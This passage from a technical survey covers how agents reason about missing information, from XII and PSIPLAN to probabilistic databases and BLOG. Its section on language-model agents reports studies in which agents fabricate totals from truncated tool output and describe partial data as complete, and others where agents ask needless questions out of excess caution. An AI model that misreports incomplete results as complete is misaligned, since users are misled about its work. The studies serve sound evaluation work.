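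These results come from a setting that suits the method unusually well, because a directory listing reports every file. A robot's camera, by contrast, can miss a cup behind a box. If the robot records its knowledge of a shelf as complete after one look, it assumes that the camera detects every object there.

### Correct information and a world that waits

XII assumes that its information is correct and that nothing else changes the world in a way that makes its records wrong. More precisely, Golden and colleagues assume that the world changes more slowly than XII plans and acts. Suppose the softbot lists /tex and another user then saves notes.tex there. The completeness statement is now false, but XII keeps it because it has not detected the change. If a plan later depends on whether notes.tex is in /tex, XII will classify "notes.tex is in /tex" as false rather than unknown.

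The actual softbot relaxed these assumptions by giving its facts and completeness statements expiry times, and it could recover from some errors. When a completeness statement expires, the agent again treats anything missing from the list as unknown, so it has a reason to look again. An expiry time limits how long the mistake can last but does not prevent it. If the time is too long, the agent relies on an outdated list, and if it is too short, the agent goes back to making most of the unnecessary listings.

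A completeness statement should also expire no later than any of the facts it covers. If "paper.tex is in /tex" expires while the statement that the list is complete remains, the query procedure will no longer find paper.tex in the first store and will return "false".

### Completeness with exceptions

An LCW statement has to hold for every instance of its formula, so one unknown instance makes it false. Babaian and Schmolze's *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* gives the example of a warehouse robot that knows all the fragile items in box B, then moves a cup into the box without knowing whether the cup is fragile. The robot no longer knows every fragile item in the box, so it has to discard the LCW statement. It then loses all the negative information the statement provided about other items, although only the cup is in doubt. XII could avoid this by examining the cup, but only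 if it had a practical way to do so.

PSIPLAN, the language that Babaian and Schmolze (2000), in *PSIPLAN*, developed for this problem, allows exceptions. Suppose a robot knows that no box contains fragile goods, except possibly one called FragileStuff. A new box, Box10, then arrives with unknown contents. PSIPLAN adds it as a second exception:

$$\bigl[\neg\text{Box}(c) \lor \neg\text{In}(g,c) \lor \neg\text{Fragile}(g)\bigr]\ \text{ except } c = \text{FragileStuff},\ c = \text{Box10}$$

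This holds for every item $g$ and every container $c$ apart from the two exceptions. If the robot may lift only boxes without fragile goods, it can still lift Box5, because Box5 is not an exception. It doesn't need a list of all the boxes or their contents.

An agent can also use exceptions to work out exactly what it has to find out. Suppose a robot has to identify the containers of fragile goods that are going to Boston. It knows that B contains fragile goods, that C might, and that no other container does. It also knows that C is going to Chicago, so it only has to check B's destination.

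*Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, 2000) uses circumscription to extend the statements in another way. XII's statements can only join atoms with "and", while the paper's allow some uses of "or" and "not". In its example, a drone's camera has covered a region, and the drone assumes that it has seen every moving vehicle there that wasn't grey. If a blue car was moving in the region, the drone concludes that it has seen it. It answers "unknown" for a grey car, for a green one that may have been parked, and for a yellow one elsewhere.

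The three methods differ in what they can do within the statements they allow:

| | XII | Doherty and colleagues | PSIPLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows exceptions | no | yes | yes |
| Finds every conclusion that follows | no | yes | yes |
| Updates its statements after an action | yes | no | yes |
| Works with an open list of objects | yes | no | yes |

Doherty and colleagues use domain closure and the unique-name assumption, so their drone reasons only about vehicles that already have names. They also handle only one state of the world at a time. PSIPLAN does better on both points, and its computation stays polynomial when the size of its statements is reasonably limited. But it describes only actions with definite effects, and like XII, it assumes that the agent's knowledge is correct and that only the agent changes the world.

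### Completeness that a source declares

An agent that queries someone else's data usually cannot run the equivalent of `ls -a`, so it depends on the publisher to declare what is complete. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) shows how publishers can write such declarations in RDF, the W3C format for graphs of simple facts, and include them in the descriptions of their data.

A query often combines several lists, and the agent needs to know whether the combined answer is complete. Suppose someone asks for the children of all the managers at a company. If the list of managers is complete and contains only Bea and Carl, the agent needs complete lists of children for only those two. To work this out, it must check the data as well as the declarations of which lists are complete, since a third manager would require a third list.

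Darari, Razniewski and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment*, developed a check that takes the data into account in this way. The general problem is $\Pi_2^P$-complete, which researchers believe makes it even harder than the coNP-complete problems of the previous section. They therefore also studied a simpler type of declaration that suits sources organised around individual entities, such as Wikidata. With an index for these declarations, the check could handle data on Wikidata's scale. They also built COOL-WD, a tool for adding completeness statements to Wikidata and checking whether a query's answer is complete.

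Payne and colleagues apply the same idea to agents that choose their sources while they plan. In one example, a medical agent searches a source for contraindications between two drugs and finds none. The agent cannot safely plan as if the drugs were compatible unless the source's table of contraindications is complete.

In their main worked example, the chair of a conference wants a list of researchers who have published recently but have never been invited speakers at a major conference. Three knowledge graphs look suitable:

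- The first defines only three of the six terms that the task needs. It contains the label "invited speaker" but no definition of it, so the agent can't be sure what the label means.
- The second defines all six terms but doesn't declare its list of invited speakers complete. An agent that read an empty result as "never invited" could put former invited speakers on the list.
- The third defines all six terms and declares the list complete, so the agent chooses it.

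The first graph might become usable if another service supplied the missing definitions. Payne and colleagues recommend replacing the second because its content is not the problem; it would suit a task that needed only the names of recorded speakers. Even the third is suitable only if its declaration covers every conference that the chair considers major.

A detailed ontology or SHACL's setting that allows only listed properties can be mistaken for the declaration of local completeness that the agent needs. The SHACL setting doesn't guarantee that the graph contains every item with a given property. Even with a detailed ontology, a query result may be empty because nobody computed what the facts imply, since some services ignore the ontology and answer from the stored facts alone.

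The proposal has not yet become a working system, and it assumes that declarations are accurate and up to date. This is a strong assumption because an agent that reads a declaration must trust its publisher, whereas the softbot ran the listing command itself. If a declaration was written before last month's conference, an agent relying on it could wrongly put one of the conference's invited speakers on the chair's list. Declarations therefore need expiry times as much as the softbot's records did.

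### Planning for objects the robot has not seen

A household robot often has to plan with objects it has not yet found. If someone asks for a mug and the robot's model contains no mug, a classical planner finds no plan. One solution is to add the mug to the model as an assumption. *Semantic Task Planning for Service Robots in Open World* (Cui, Shuai and Chen, 2020) describes a service robot that assumes any object mentioned in a command exists, plans on that assumption, and checks it with its sensors while carrying out the plan.

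Arnob, Merlin and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Task Planning with Missing Objects using Learning-Informed Object Search*, add a "find" action, which an ordinary planner treats as certain to succeed. The uncertainty goes into the cost of the action. For a search that starts with container $c$, the expected cost is:

$$Q(c) = \text{go to } c \text{ and search it} + P(c) \times \text{pick up and deliver} + (1 - P(c)) \times Q(\text{next container})$$

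A neural network estimates $P(c)$, the probability that the object is in $c$, from the layout of other homes. Suppose a mug is in the cupboard with probability 0.1 and otherwise in the dishwasher. Reaching and searching the cupboard costs 2, and the dishwasher 5. Going from either to the other and searching it costs 4. If we ignore picking up and delivering the mug, starting with the cupboard has an expected cost of 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6. Starting with the dishwasher has an expected cost of 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4, so the robot should go there first, although it is further away.

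In 200 simulated searches, this method improved by 59.9% on always trying the nearest container. Arnob and colleagues had a Spot robot deliver a water bottle and a phone in a home-like space with nine places to search. In one arrangement, the robot finished in 174 seconds after searching two places with this method, but took 311 seconds and searched all nine when it always tried the nearest place. The method was slightly slower than the alternatives when the bottle was on a desk and the phone on a couch, which was unlikely based on the training data.

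The robot still needs a list of the objects that exist and a map of the places they might be, but it doesn't need to know which object is in which place. If a visitor has taken the only mug home, the planner can't assign "find" a correct cost, because it assumes that the search will succeed.

*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats more of the world as unknown. When a robot's model lacks something the task requires, a language model proposes hypotheses, such as "there may be a plate in fridge2". Each hypothesis starts as unknown and usually comes with a condition for testing it. To test whether the plate is there, the robot has to be at the fridge with the door open. A second hypothesis, that the plate is orange, makes sense only if the plate exists, and the robot has to be holding the plate to test it.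 The system can also propose unknown effects of actions, for example that pressing a certain button may turn on the kitchen light.

The planner adds these tests to the plan alongside the task's steps. A model that interprets images then judges each hypothesis true or false, and the robot replans if necessary. The system also records which hypotheses have failed so the language model doesn't propose them again. One weakness is that the robot treats a hypothesis without a test condition as true.

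The method also generates hypotheses only from what the goal seems to require. If the lunch robot had to serve a meal, the method could generate hypotheses about where to find plates. It probably wouldn't generate the hypothesis that grapefruit might interact with the grandfather's medicine, because the robot could serve the meal without knowing that.

A robot can complete every action in its plan and still fail to achieve its goal if it discovers another object along the way. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) studies this problem with tasks such as putting groceries in a cupboard and mugs in a closed container. The robot keeps a memory of the objects it has seen and treats any object in view that is not in that memory as newly discovered. It then has to decide whether to change the rest of its plan.

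If a second mug comes into view, the robot can add it to the plan, much as XII would add a subgoal for another file. But if no other mug appears, the robot cannot conclude that it has put away all the mugs unless it has looked everywhere a mug could be or has some other reason to treat its list of mugs as complete.

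## Testing how language-model agents treat missing information

XII answers "false" only when one of its completeness statements covers the question, because its designers programmed that check. A *language-model agent*, a language model connected to tools such as a file system or a database, has no such check. How it interprets missing information depends on its training and the wording of its prompt, so it may treat one empty search result as "no" and the next as "unknown". Anyone who wants the agent to follow a particular rule has to state the rule and then test whether the agent applies it.

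### The same facts under three rules

Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 320 scenarios for *ClosureBench* in eight domains, such as hospital access and procurement. They gave each scenario to the models three times, once under each of the open-world, closed-world and local closed-world assumptions, and kept the facts, rules and question the same. The prompt states which assumption applies and which predicates are complete, so the model doesn't have to judge whether a record is complete.

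In the deployment scenario, the only fact is that Service F passed its unit tests. The only rule is that a service may deploy to production if it passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The model must classify "Service F may deploy to production" as true, false or unknown. Since no fact mentions approval, the rule does not apply, and the answer depends on the assumption:

| Assumption | Complete predicates | Correct answer |
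|---|---|---|
| Open world | none | unknown |
| Closed world | all five in the vocabulary | false |
| Local closed world | "has deployment approval", "may deploy" | false |

If the local list included approval but not "may deploy", the correct answer would be "unknown". The missing approval would count as false, but the rule gives one way for a service to qualify without excluding others. The typical mistake is to answer "unknown" in the third row, even though "may deploy" is on the list.

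In 192 of the scenarios, the correct answer depends on the assumption. The other 128 are controls, in which the facts settle the answer under all three assumptions. Because of these controls, a model can score well overall while ignoring the assumption. Suppose a model handles stated and derivable facts correctly but treats every missing fact as unknown. It gets all 384 control questions right, along with the 192 open-world versions of the other scenarios and the 96 local versions in which the predicate is open. That makes 672 out of 960, or 70%.

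Belardinelli and colleagues therefore also score whole scenarios, giving credit only if the model answers all three versions correctly. The fixed policy scores 0% on the 192 switching scenarios. They report that a second fixed policy scores 90% overall and 0% on switching scenarios, but these figures are incompatible because one mistake in each of the 192 scenarios would limit the overall score to 80%.

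### Closing too much and closing too little

Three further tests use the same scenarios to see whether mistakes about absence lead to mistakes in what an agent does:

- **Action.** The model approves a request, denies it or asks for more information. A needless question is one it asks when a complete record already justifies a denial.
- **Two sources.** One source is complete for certain predicates and the other is partial. The model can wrongly close the partial source, or wrongly leave the complete one open.
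- **Update.** Over three turns, the prompt declares nothing complete, then everything, then a shorter list. In half of the conversations, the shorter list still covers the question, so the answer should stay "false". The mistake is to go back to "unknown".

The table shows the results as percentages. The first two columns are scores, and the other four are error rates:

| Model | Overall | Switching scenarios | Needless questions | Closed the partial source | Left the complete source open | Went back to "unknown" |
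|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71 | 18 | 46 | 3 | 71 | 97 |
| Mistral Small | 80 | 28 | 39 | 8 | 77 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90 | 69 | 21 | 30 | 5 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 77 | 22 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 96 | 78 | 23 | 0 | 29 | 33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Most of the errors come from too much caution. DeepSeek Pro, for example, answered every local question correctly when the predicate was open, but only 62% when it was complete. In the two-source test, however, DeepSeek Flash mostly made the opposite mistake, treating the partial source as complete in 30% of the relevant cases. A prompt urging more caution might help DeepSeek Flash there, but it would be wrong for Mistral Medium, which never treated the partial source as complete and often ignored the complete one.

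A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Mistral Medium gave the correct truth value in 92% of the two-source cases, but it also chose the right source and treated missing information correctly in only 79% of them.

These runs used a temperature of 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. At a temperature of 1, DeepSeek Pro's overall score fell only from 94% to 91%, but its switching score fell from 77% to 61%. A designer who runs an agent at a higher temperature should test it at that temperature.

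The six models did not include the strongest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those may well match Maverick, whose near-perfect score also suggests that the questions are clear and correctly labelled. But Scout scored 18% and Maverick 99%, even though both belong to the Llama 4 family, so inferring one model's score from another's is risky. Belardinelli and colleagues also generated the scenarios from templates and gave the models no tools to run. Their results therefore concern how well a model follows a stated rule, which a working agent often doesn't have.

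### Incomplete data that looks complete

An agent that queries a database may receive only some of the rows, with no sign that others are missing. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studied what agents do in such cases. The researchers gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases, a local web server and a command line, and made one tool fail during each run. The agents used Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

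In one run, the agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the true total was $48,750. It correctly added the rows it received, but wrongly described them as "all rows" because it had assumed, without evidence, that the result was complete.

Kaynar and colleagues count an answer as *fabricated* if it asserts a wrong or unsupported value, so the term includes both invented numbers and honest sums of incomplete data. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs with partial data and 15.3% of runs where the system denied permission to read a file. After a denial, they usually reported that they couldn't get the data. The figure for partial data is probably too low, because the fault left the tool's output unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

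A denial of permission and a truncated table differ in more than what the agent sees, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the same call failed at the same point and only the returned content varied:

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Reported a failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| A valid but empty result | 56% | 20% | 25% |
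| A message that the data were unavailable | 61% | 16% | 24% |

Agents did better with no data than with partial data. Every task had another route to the answer, and agents with no data were probably more likely to look for it, since an agent with half a table has no obvious reason to look elsewhere. In 91% of runs where tools returned partial or corrupted data, agents repeated the call at most once.

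Prompting helped only with visible failures. An instruction to report unavailable data and never invent values cut fabrication after permission denials from 15% to 6%, but fabrication after partial data rose from 38% to 40%. A monitoring system did slightly better on partial data, reducing fabrication to 32%. It combined a stronger language model with code that checked whether the numbers in an answer appeared in the tools' output or could be recomputed from it, but a sum of only half the rows would pass this check. The monitor also started only after an error appeared, so it did not intervene in most of the partial-data runs.

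In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) distinguished noticing a fault from recovering from it. The study tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 24 tasks in simulated environments such as travel booking and share trading. A loud failure produced an error message, for example when a tool timed out or disappeared. A quiet failure returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

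The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with loud failures and 58.8% of those with quiet ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials when the tool had worked correctly, so some apparent detections of quiet failures may have been false alarms. Kraishan grouped missing list items with other wrong values, so the 58.8% isn't a detection rate for incomplete data alone. Detection also depended on what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as missing it.

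Kraishan also told two of the models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. The detection rate for quiet failures barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. In earlier experiments that Kraishan cites, a short warning helped models judging a single tool output. Checking may be harder for an agent in the middle of a longer task, or the agent may have nothing to compare the result with. If a tool returned the total number of rows along with the data, the agent would at least have a way to detect a truncated table.

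Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026. Developers test some tool failures themselves. For example, the table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a "Broken Search Tool" test among the checks for deceptive interactions with users.

### Declining to answer, and guessing

Information can also be missing from the question itself. If a vet prescribes 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, nobody can calculate the dose without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain *abstention*, which includes saying "I don't know", asking for the weight or pointing out that it is missing. It contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have false premises, some have no known answer, and others are mathematics problems with necessary information deleted. The main score is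 the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

Results in *AbstentionBench* ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on another, and larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models given extra reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on. Their reasoning often expressed uncertainty that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. The models tested in *AbstentionBench* included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

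The evidence on reasoning is mixed, partly because the studies compared different things. When Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning from the same agents, fabrication after partial data rose from 38% to 52%. Kirichenko and colleagues instead compared models with different training. Kraishan's reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts, but only two of the three pairs differed in training. The third pair was Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking on and off. It noticed 6.2 points fewer faults with thinking on, though the difference was not significant in every analysis. Writing out the steps may help an agent notice a gap, while training that rewards definite answers may teach it to answer anyway, but the Claude result doesn't fit this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that such training explains their own results, but they did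 not test this directly.

They also found that describing in the prompt when to abstain made models abstain more often, which fits the results on tool failures. The wording of the prednisone question makes it clear that the weight is missing, whereas a truncated table may contain no sign that data is missing.

A third kind of test concerns facts that a model has to recall from its training. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks factual questions and calculates a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

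$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

One way to test how a model treats missing information is to measure the share of its responses that are wrong, leaving out the correct ones. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines 12, its rate is 18/30, or 60%, although only 18% of all its responses are wrong. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives November 2026 rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate, 4%, at lower effort settings. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was next at 8%, so a low rate shows that a model declines to guess, not that it knows much.

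Scores for abstention or guessing cannot replace a test like *ClosureBench*. A model can do well on unanswerable questions by saying "I don't know" more often, but most errors in *ClosureBench* came from answering "unknown" when a complete record justified "false". Training a model to abstain more could therefore raise its score on unanswerable questions while lowering its score on *ClosureBench*.

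### A test procedure

To test an agent that handles deployment requests, a tester can take a request with no recorded approval and write three prompts asking whether the service has approval. The first prompt describes the approval list as complete, the second doesn't describe any list as complete, and the third describes only an unrelated list as complete. The prompts are otherwise identical. The correct answers are "no", "unknown" and "unknown", and the agent passes only if it gets all three right.

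The tester should repeat this with many requests, using real users' varied wording, and include controls where the record settles the answer. Some conversations should change the list of complete sources partway through, because several models in *ClosureBench* failed when the list changed.

The next step is to truncate results without an error message. The tester picks tasks with known answers, such as counting the services that failed a security check, and runs each task with the full data, with half of the rows removed, and with an explicit refusal in place of the data. The agent needs some way to discover the truncation, such as a separate tool that returns the row count. Otherwise, the test can't distinguish a careless agent from one that couldn't have known.

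Each task also needs several runs without tool faults. In Kraishan's study, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. If the study had used a single fault-free run for comparison, three of the four faults would have seemed to harm recovery, even though their effects were within normal variation.

The tester should then count the two kinds of error about absence separately:

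| Record | Agent answers "no" | Agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | correct | needless question |
| Incomplete | wrong denial | correct |

Suppose the test has 100 cases in each row. Agent A makes 10 wrong denials and asks no needless questions, so its accuracy is 95%. Agent B makes no wrong denials but asks 30 needless questions, so its accuracy is 85%. If a wrong denial does 20 times as much harm as a needless question on average, A's errors do as much harm as 200 needless questions, and B is the better choice despite its lower accuracy. A is better only if a wrong denial does less than three times as much harm as a needless question. Confident answers based on truncated data need a separate count, because they are often wrong totals rather than denials.

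The harm from a wrong "no" also depends on what the agent does next. In the action test of *ClosureBench*, "false" always leads to a refusal, so wrongly treating a source as complete can delay a deployment but never causes one. But if an agent checking a patient for an allergy concludes "no", it can go ahead with the drug. A test for such an agent needs cases where a wrong "no" leads to action, because an agent tested only on approval requests could pass and still make the more dangerous mistake.

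## Giving probability to objects and hypotheses that are not listed

The tests in the previous section mark an answer as "yes", "no" or "unknown". An agent that reasons with probabilities can be more precise. It can put the chance of an unrecorded allergy at 0.005 or at 0.05 and act on the difference. But it has to spread its probability over some list of possibilities, and anything missing from the list gets none. Bayes' theorem then keeps a missing hypothesis $H$ at zero, whatever evidence $E$ arrives:

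$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(E)} = \frac{0 \times P(E \mid H)}{P(E)} = 0$$

Giving unlisted hypotheses probability zero is in one respect worse than Reiter's closed-world assumption. A closed-world agent that has concluded that c does not teach B withdraws the conclusion when someone records that c does. An agent that has given a hypothesis probability zero cannot raise that probability by updating on evidence, so someone has to add the hypothesis to the list.

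### Small worlds

Leonard Savage built the standard theory of decisions under personal probability in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), but he knew that nobody could list every possibility. Taken literally, the theory requires people to choose one policy for their whole lives, considering every possible state of the world. Savage thought nobody could plan even a picnic that way. He therefore applied the theory to *small worlds*, simplified descriptions that keep only the distinctions that seem relevant to the decision.

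In Savage's best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. This small world has two states, one where the sixth egg is good and one where it is rotten. Each state merges many more detailed situations. "The sixth egg is good" covers situations where Ana is allergic to eggs and situations where she isn't. Merging does no harm if the differences don't affect the choice, but Savage saw that a small world could satisfy all his axioms and still give probabilities that disagree with those of a more detailed one.

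The example also takes for granted that the five eggs in the bowl are good. Suppose the lunch robot uses this small world and gives the sixth egg a 0.05 chance of being rotten. It then detects a faint smell of sulphur. A rotten egg still in its shell would cause that with probability 0.02, and six good eggs would with probability 0.001. The chance that the sixth egg is rotten rises to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.02}{0.05 \times 0.02 + 0.95 \times 0.001} \approx 0.51$$

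The robot may well throw the sixth egg away and cook the other five, one of which is rotten. It gave a rotten egg in the bowl zero probability, so it could only attribute the smell to the egg on its list. A very small prior probability for a rotten egg in the bowl would have prevented this. If that prior is 0.01, and such an egg would cause the smell nine times out of ten, the smell raises the probability to about 0.82.

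The statistician Dennis Lindley advised giving probability zero only to logical impossibilities. He called this Cromwell's rule. The robot can follow it for a rotten egg in the bowl, because it can describe one. It is harder to follow for millions of unlisted facts, for objects without names, and for hypotheses that nobody has thought of.

### Unlisted facts

A *probabilistic database* stores each fact with a probability and usually treats the facts as independent. The standard version makes the closed-world assumption by giving every fact it doesn't store a probability of zero. Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck (2016), in *Open-World Probabilistic Databases*, objected that this conflicts with how people build such databases. Programs extract facts from the web, keep the most probable ones and discard the rest. In NELL, one such database, 99% of the stored facts had a probability above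 0.91. A standard database then treats a discarded fact as impossible, even if the program found it fairly likely. If new web pages later support that fact, the program adds it, although Bayesian updating can't raise a probability from zero.

Storing a probability for every possible fact is infeasible. With 7 billion people, a table giving the probability that each pair are siblings would take 196 exabytes (196 billion gigabytes). Ceylan and colleagues instead let each unlisted fact have any probability from 0 to a limit $\lambda$. One natural limit is the threshold below which the program discards facts. A query then returns the lowest and highest probabilities it can have under any permitted assignment.

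These intervals can distinguish questions that the closed-world assumption treats alike. NELL gave probability zero both to the actor Pattinson having worked for the director Hardwicke and to his having worked for at least one director, although both statements are true. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the upper bounds become 0.51 and 0.82, so the more general statement now has the higher upper bound, as it should.

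Questions about whether *anything* of some kind exists are harder. Suppose a database covers 10,000 customers and lists none of them as having a certain rare allergy. Someone asks whether at least one of them has it. The lower bound is 0, because every unlisted fact may be false. The upper bound comes from giving all of them probability $\lambda$:

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^{10{,}000}$$

| $\lambda$ | Customers with the allergy, on average, if every fact has probability $\lambda$ | Upper bound for "at least one" |
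|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | about 0.99995 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | about 0.63 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | about 0.095 |

With $\lambda = 0.001$, the answer is a range from 0 to 0.99995, which is too wide to tell us much, even though a chance of one in 1,000 sounds cautious for a single customer. Only the last row gives a useful answer, and a discard threshold of 0.9 would be far too high to give a useful one.

*On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (Friedman and Van den Broeck, 2019) attributes the problem to the assumption that every missing fact could be fairly likely at the same time. A database with no job data for most people should not allow for nearly all of them being scientists. The paper proposes capping the average probability in a table, using summary statistics that a designer often has. In the allergy example, suppose each customer may still have a probability of up to 0.001,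 but the average may not exceed 0.00001. In the worst case, 100 customers are at 0.001 and the other 9,900 are at zero, so the upper bound falls to 0.095.

A cap doesn't always help this much. In a test with 500 people, Friedman and Van den Broeck asked whether any of them was a scientist living in Springfield. The closed-world answer was 0 and the uncapped upper bound was $1 - 10^{-191}$. Capping scientists at 5% and Springfield residents at 0.5% lowered the upper bound only to 0.96, because the bound assumes the arrangement that makes such a person most likely to exist.

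For queries without "not", the uncapped method takes almost no extra computation. The agent gives every unlisted fact the same probability, so it can handle them as a group without listing them. If a query contains "not", raising the probability of one fact may lower the probability of the answer, so the agent has to decide for each fact whether to raise its probability. Ceylan and colleagues proved that some queries that take polynomial time in an ordinary probabilistic database become NP-complete in an open one. Caps add computation in a similar way, because the agent must choose where to put a limited amount of probability.

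These methods still assume a fixed, finite list of objects. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) allows infinitely many. To add new facts while preserving the old information, it requires the extended database to give the original probabilities when we assume that the true state of the world is one the original database allowed. A constant $\lambda$ no longer works, because if infinitely many independent facts each had a probability of 0.001, infinitely many of them would almost certainly be true. The probabilities must instead shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

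### Unknown objects

An agent can also assign probabilities to how many objects there are. Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) introduced BLOG (short for Bayesian logic), a language for writing models that do this. A BLOG model describes an imaginary process that creates a world step by step. Some steps create objects, and others give the objects properties or determine what the agent observes.

*Introduction to BLOG Syntax* (Milch, 2007) starts with an urn that contains an unknown number of balls. The number follows a Poisson distribution with mean 6, and each ball is equally likely to be blue or green. The agent draws a ball, sees its colour correctly 80% of the time, and puts it back. The balls have no labels, so the agent can't tell whether it has drawn the same one twice.

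Before any colours are observed, the chance that two draws picked the same ball is about 0.21, averaged over the possible numbers of balls. If both draws looked blue, the chance rises to about 0.26. If one looked blue and the other green, it falls to about 0.14, and it stays above zero because one of the observations may be wrong. The unique-name assumption would have made the chance zero in every case by treating "the first ball" and "the second ball" as different things.

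An agent can use models of this kind to answer questions about objects that nobody has observed. In one of Milch's examples, it can ask how likely it is that a given author has written a paper that no one in the collection cites. Another example concerns aircraft on a radar screen. In a simplified version, the number of aircraft has a Poisson distribution with mean 6, each sweep of the radar detects each aircraft with probability 0.9, and there are no false alarms. After one sweep, the number of undetected aircraft has a Poisson distribution with mean 0.6, so the probability of at least one is $1 - e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.45. If detections are independent across sweeps, this probability falls to about 0.006 after three sweeps. The agent can then treat its list of aircraft as complete for many purposes, much as XII did after listing a directory, but it also has the probability that the list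 is incomplete.

That figure depends heavily on the prior. With a Poisson prior, the number of undetected aircraft is independent of the number detected, so it is 0.45 whether the radar has found two aircraft or twelve. This is reasonable if the designer knows how busy the airspace usually is. If the designer was only guessing, finding twelve aircraft ought to suggest that the guess was too low, and the model should include uncertainty about the prior's mean.

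The most substantial application is monitoring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. About 120 seismic stations report thousands of detections a day, up to 90% of them false, and the monitors have to infer which earthquakes and explosions took place. Arora, Russell and Sudderth's *NET-VISA* describes a system that treats the number of events as unknown, with an average of 4.6 per hour, and looks for the set of events that best explains the detections. The system also lowers the probability of a supposed event if a station that would normally have detected it recorded nothing. Older methods typically ignored such stations.

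Most earthquakes happen where earlier ones did, so NET-VISA takes 99.9% of its location probability from historical events. It spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over the Earth's surface, to allow for explosions and for earthquakes in new places. Without this share, a test site far from any fault could have a prior probability close to zero. At 4.6 events an hour, it amounts to about 40 events a year worldwide. In a test on seven days of data, NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the system then in use, without reporting more false ones. Analysts at the monitoring centre in Vienna began using its results in 2018.

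The designers could reserve probability for unexpected places because they had fully described what a place is. BLOG likewise leaves open how many objects exist, but not what kinds. Every object in a BLOG model must either be listed as guaranteed or come from a statement that generates objects of a declared type. A robot with such a model could allow for a visiting cousin at lunch, but if its only types of bulb were onion, shallot and garlic, it could not allow for a daffodil bulb on the counter.

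### How often something new turns up

The Good-Turing estimator, used earlier for Wikidata's recall, also lets an agent estimate the probability that its next observation will be of a kind it has never seen. If $f_1$ kinds have appeared exactly once in $n$ observations, this probability is about $f_1/n$. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose a support agent has handled 1,000 requests, and 30 kinds of request have come up only once. The chance that the next request is of a new kind is about 30/1,000, or 3%. This estimate comes from picking one of the 1,000 requests at random and treating it as if it had just arrived. Its kind would be new only if none of the other 999 requests were of that kind, which is true for 30 of the 1,000.

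The estimate measures how often unseen kinds will appear but doesn't show how many there are. The missing 3% could be one moderately common kind or 10,000 rare ones. A low estimate also doesn't rule out a dangerous kind, since a kind that makes up one request in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 1,000 requests. If that kind would do serious damage, the agent needs a reason other than the low estimate to ignore it.

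Besides independent draws, the method needs a source that doesn't change. If the company launches a product tomorrow, most of the next day's requests may be new, and the agent couldn't have predicted this from the first 1,000. The agent must also notice when a request is new. If it forces every request into an existing category, it will find few categories with a single example and conclude that little is left to discover.

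### The catch-all hypothesis

Hypotheses are harder to sample than requests, so the usual proposal is to add one more hypothesis to the list. Abner Shimony argued in 1970 that scientists weigh only hypotheses someone has seriously proposed, and that they should reserve some probability for the *catch-all hypothesis* that none of these is true. The probabilities then add up to one even if the list of proposed hypotheses is incomplete.

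The difficulty comes with the first piece of evidence. To update a hypothesis, an agent needs to know how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence, and "something else is true" doesn't predict anything definite. Suppose the grandfather keeps feeling dizzy, and the robot considers dehydration and low blood sugar, each with probability 0.45. The catch-all gets 0.1. The robot then learns that he was dizzy on five mornings when he had eaten and drunk normally. Dehydration gives this a probability of 0.01 and low blood sugar 0.02. For the catch-all, call it $x$:

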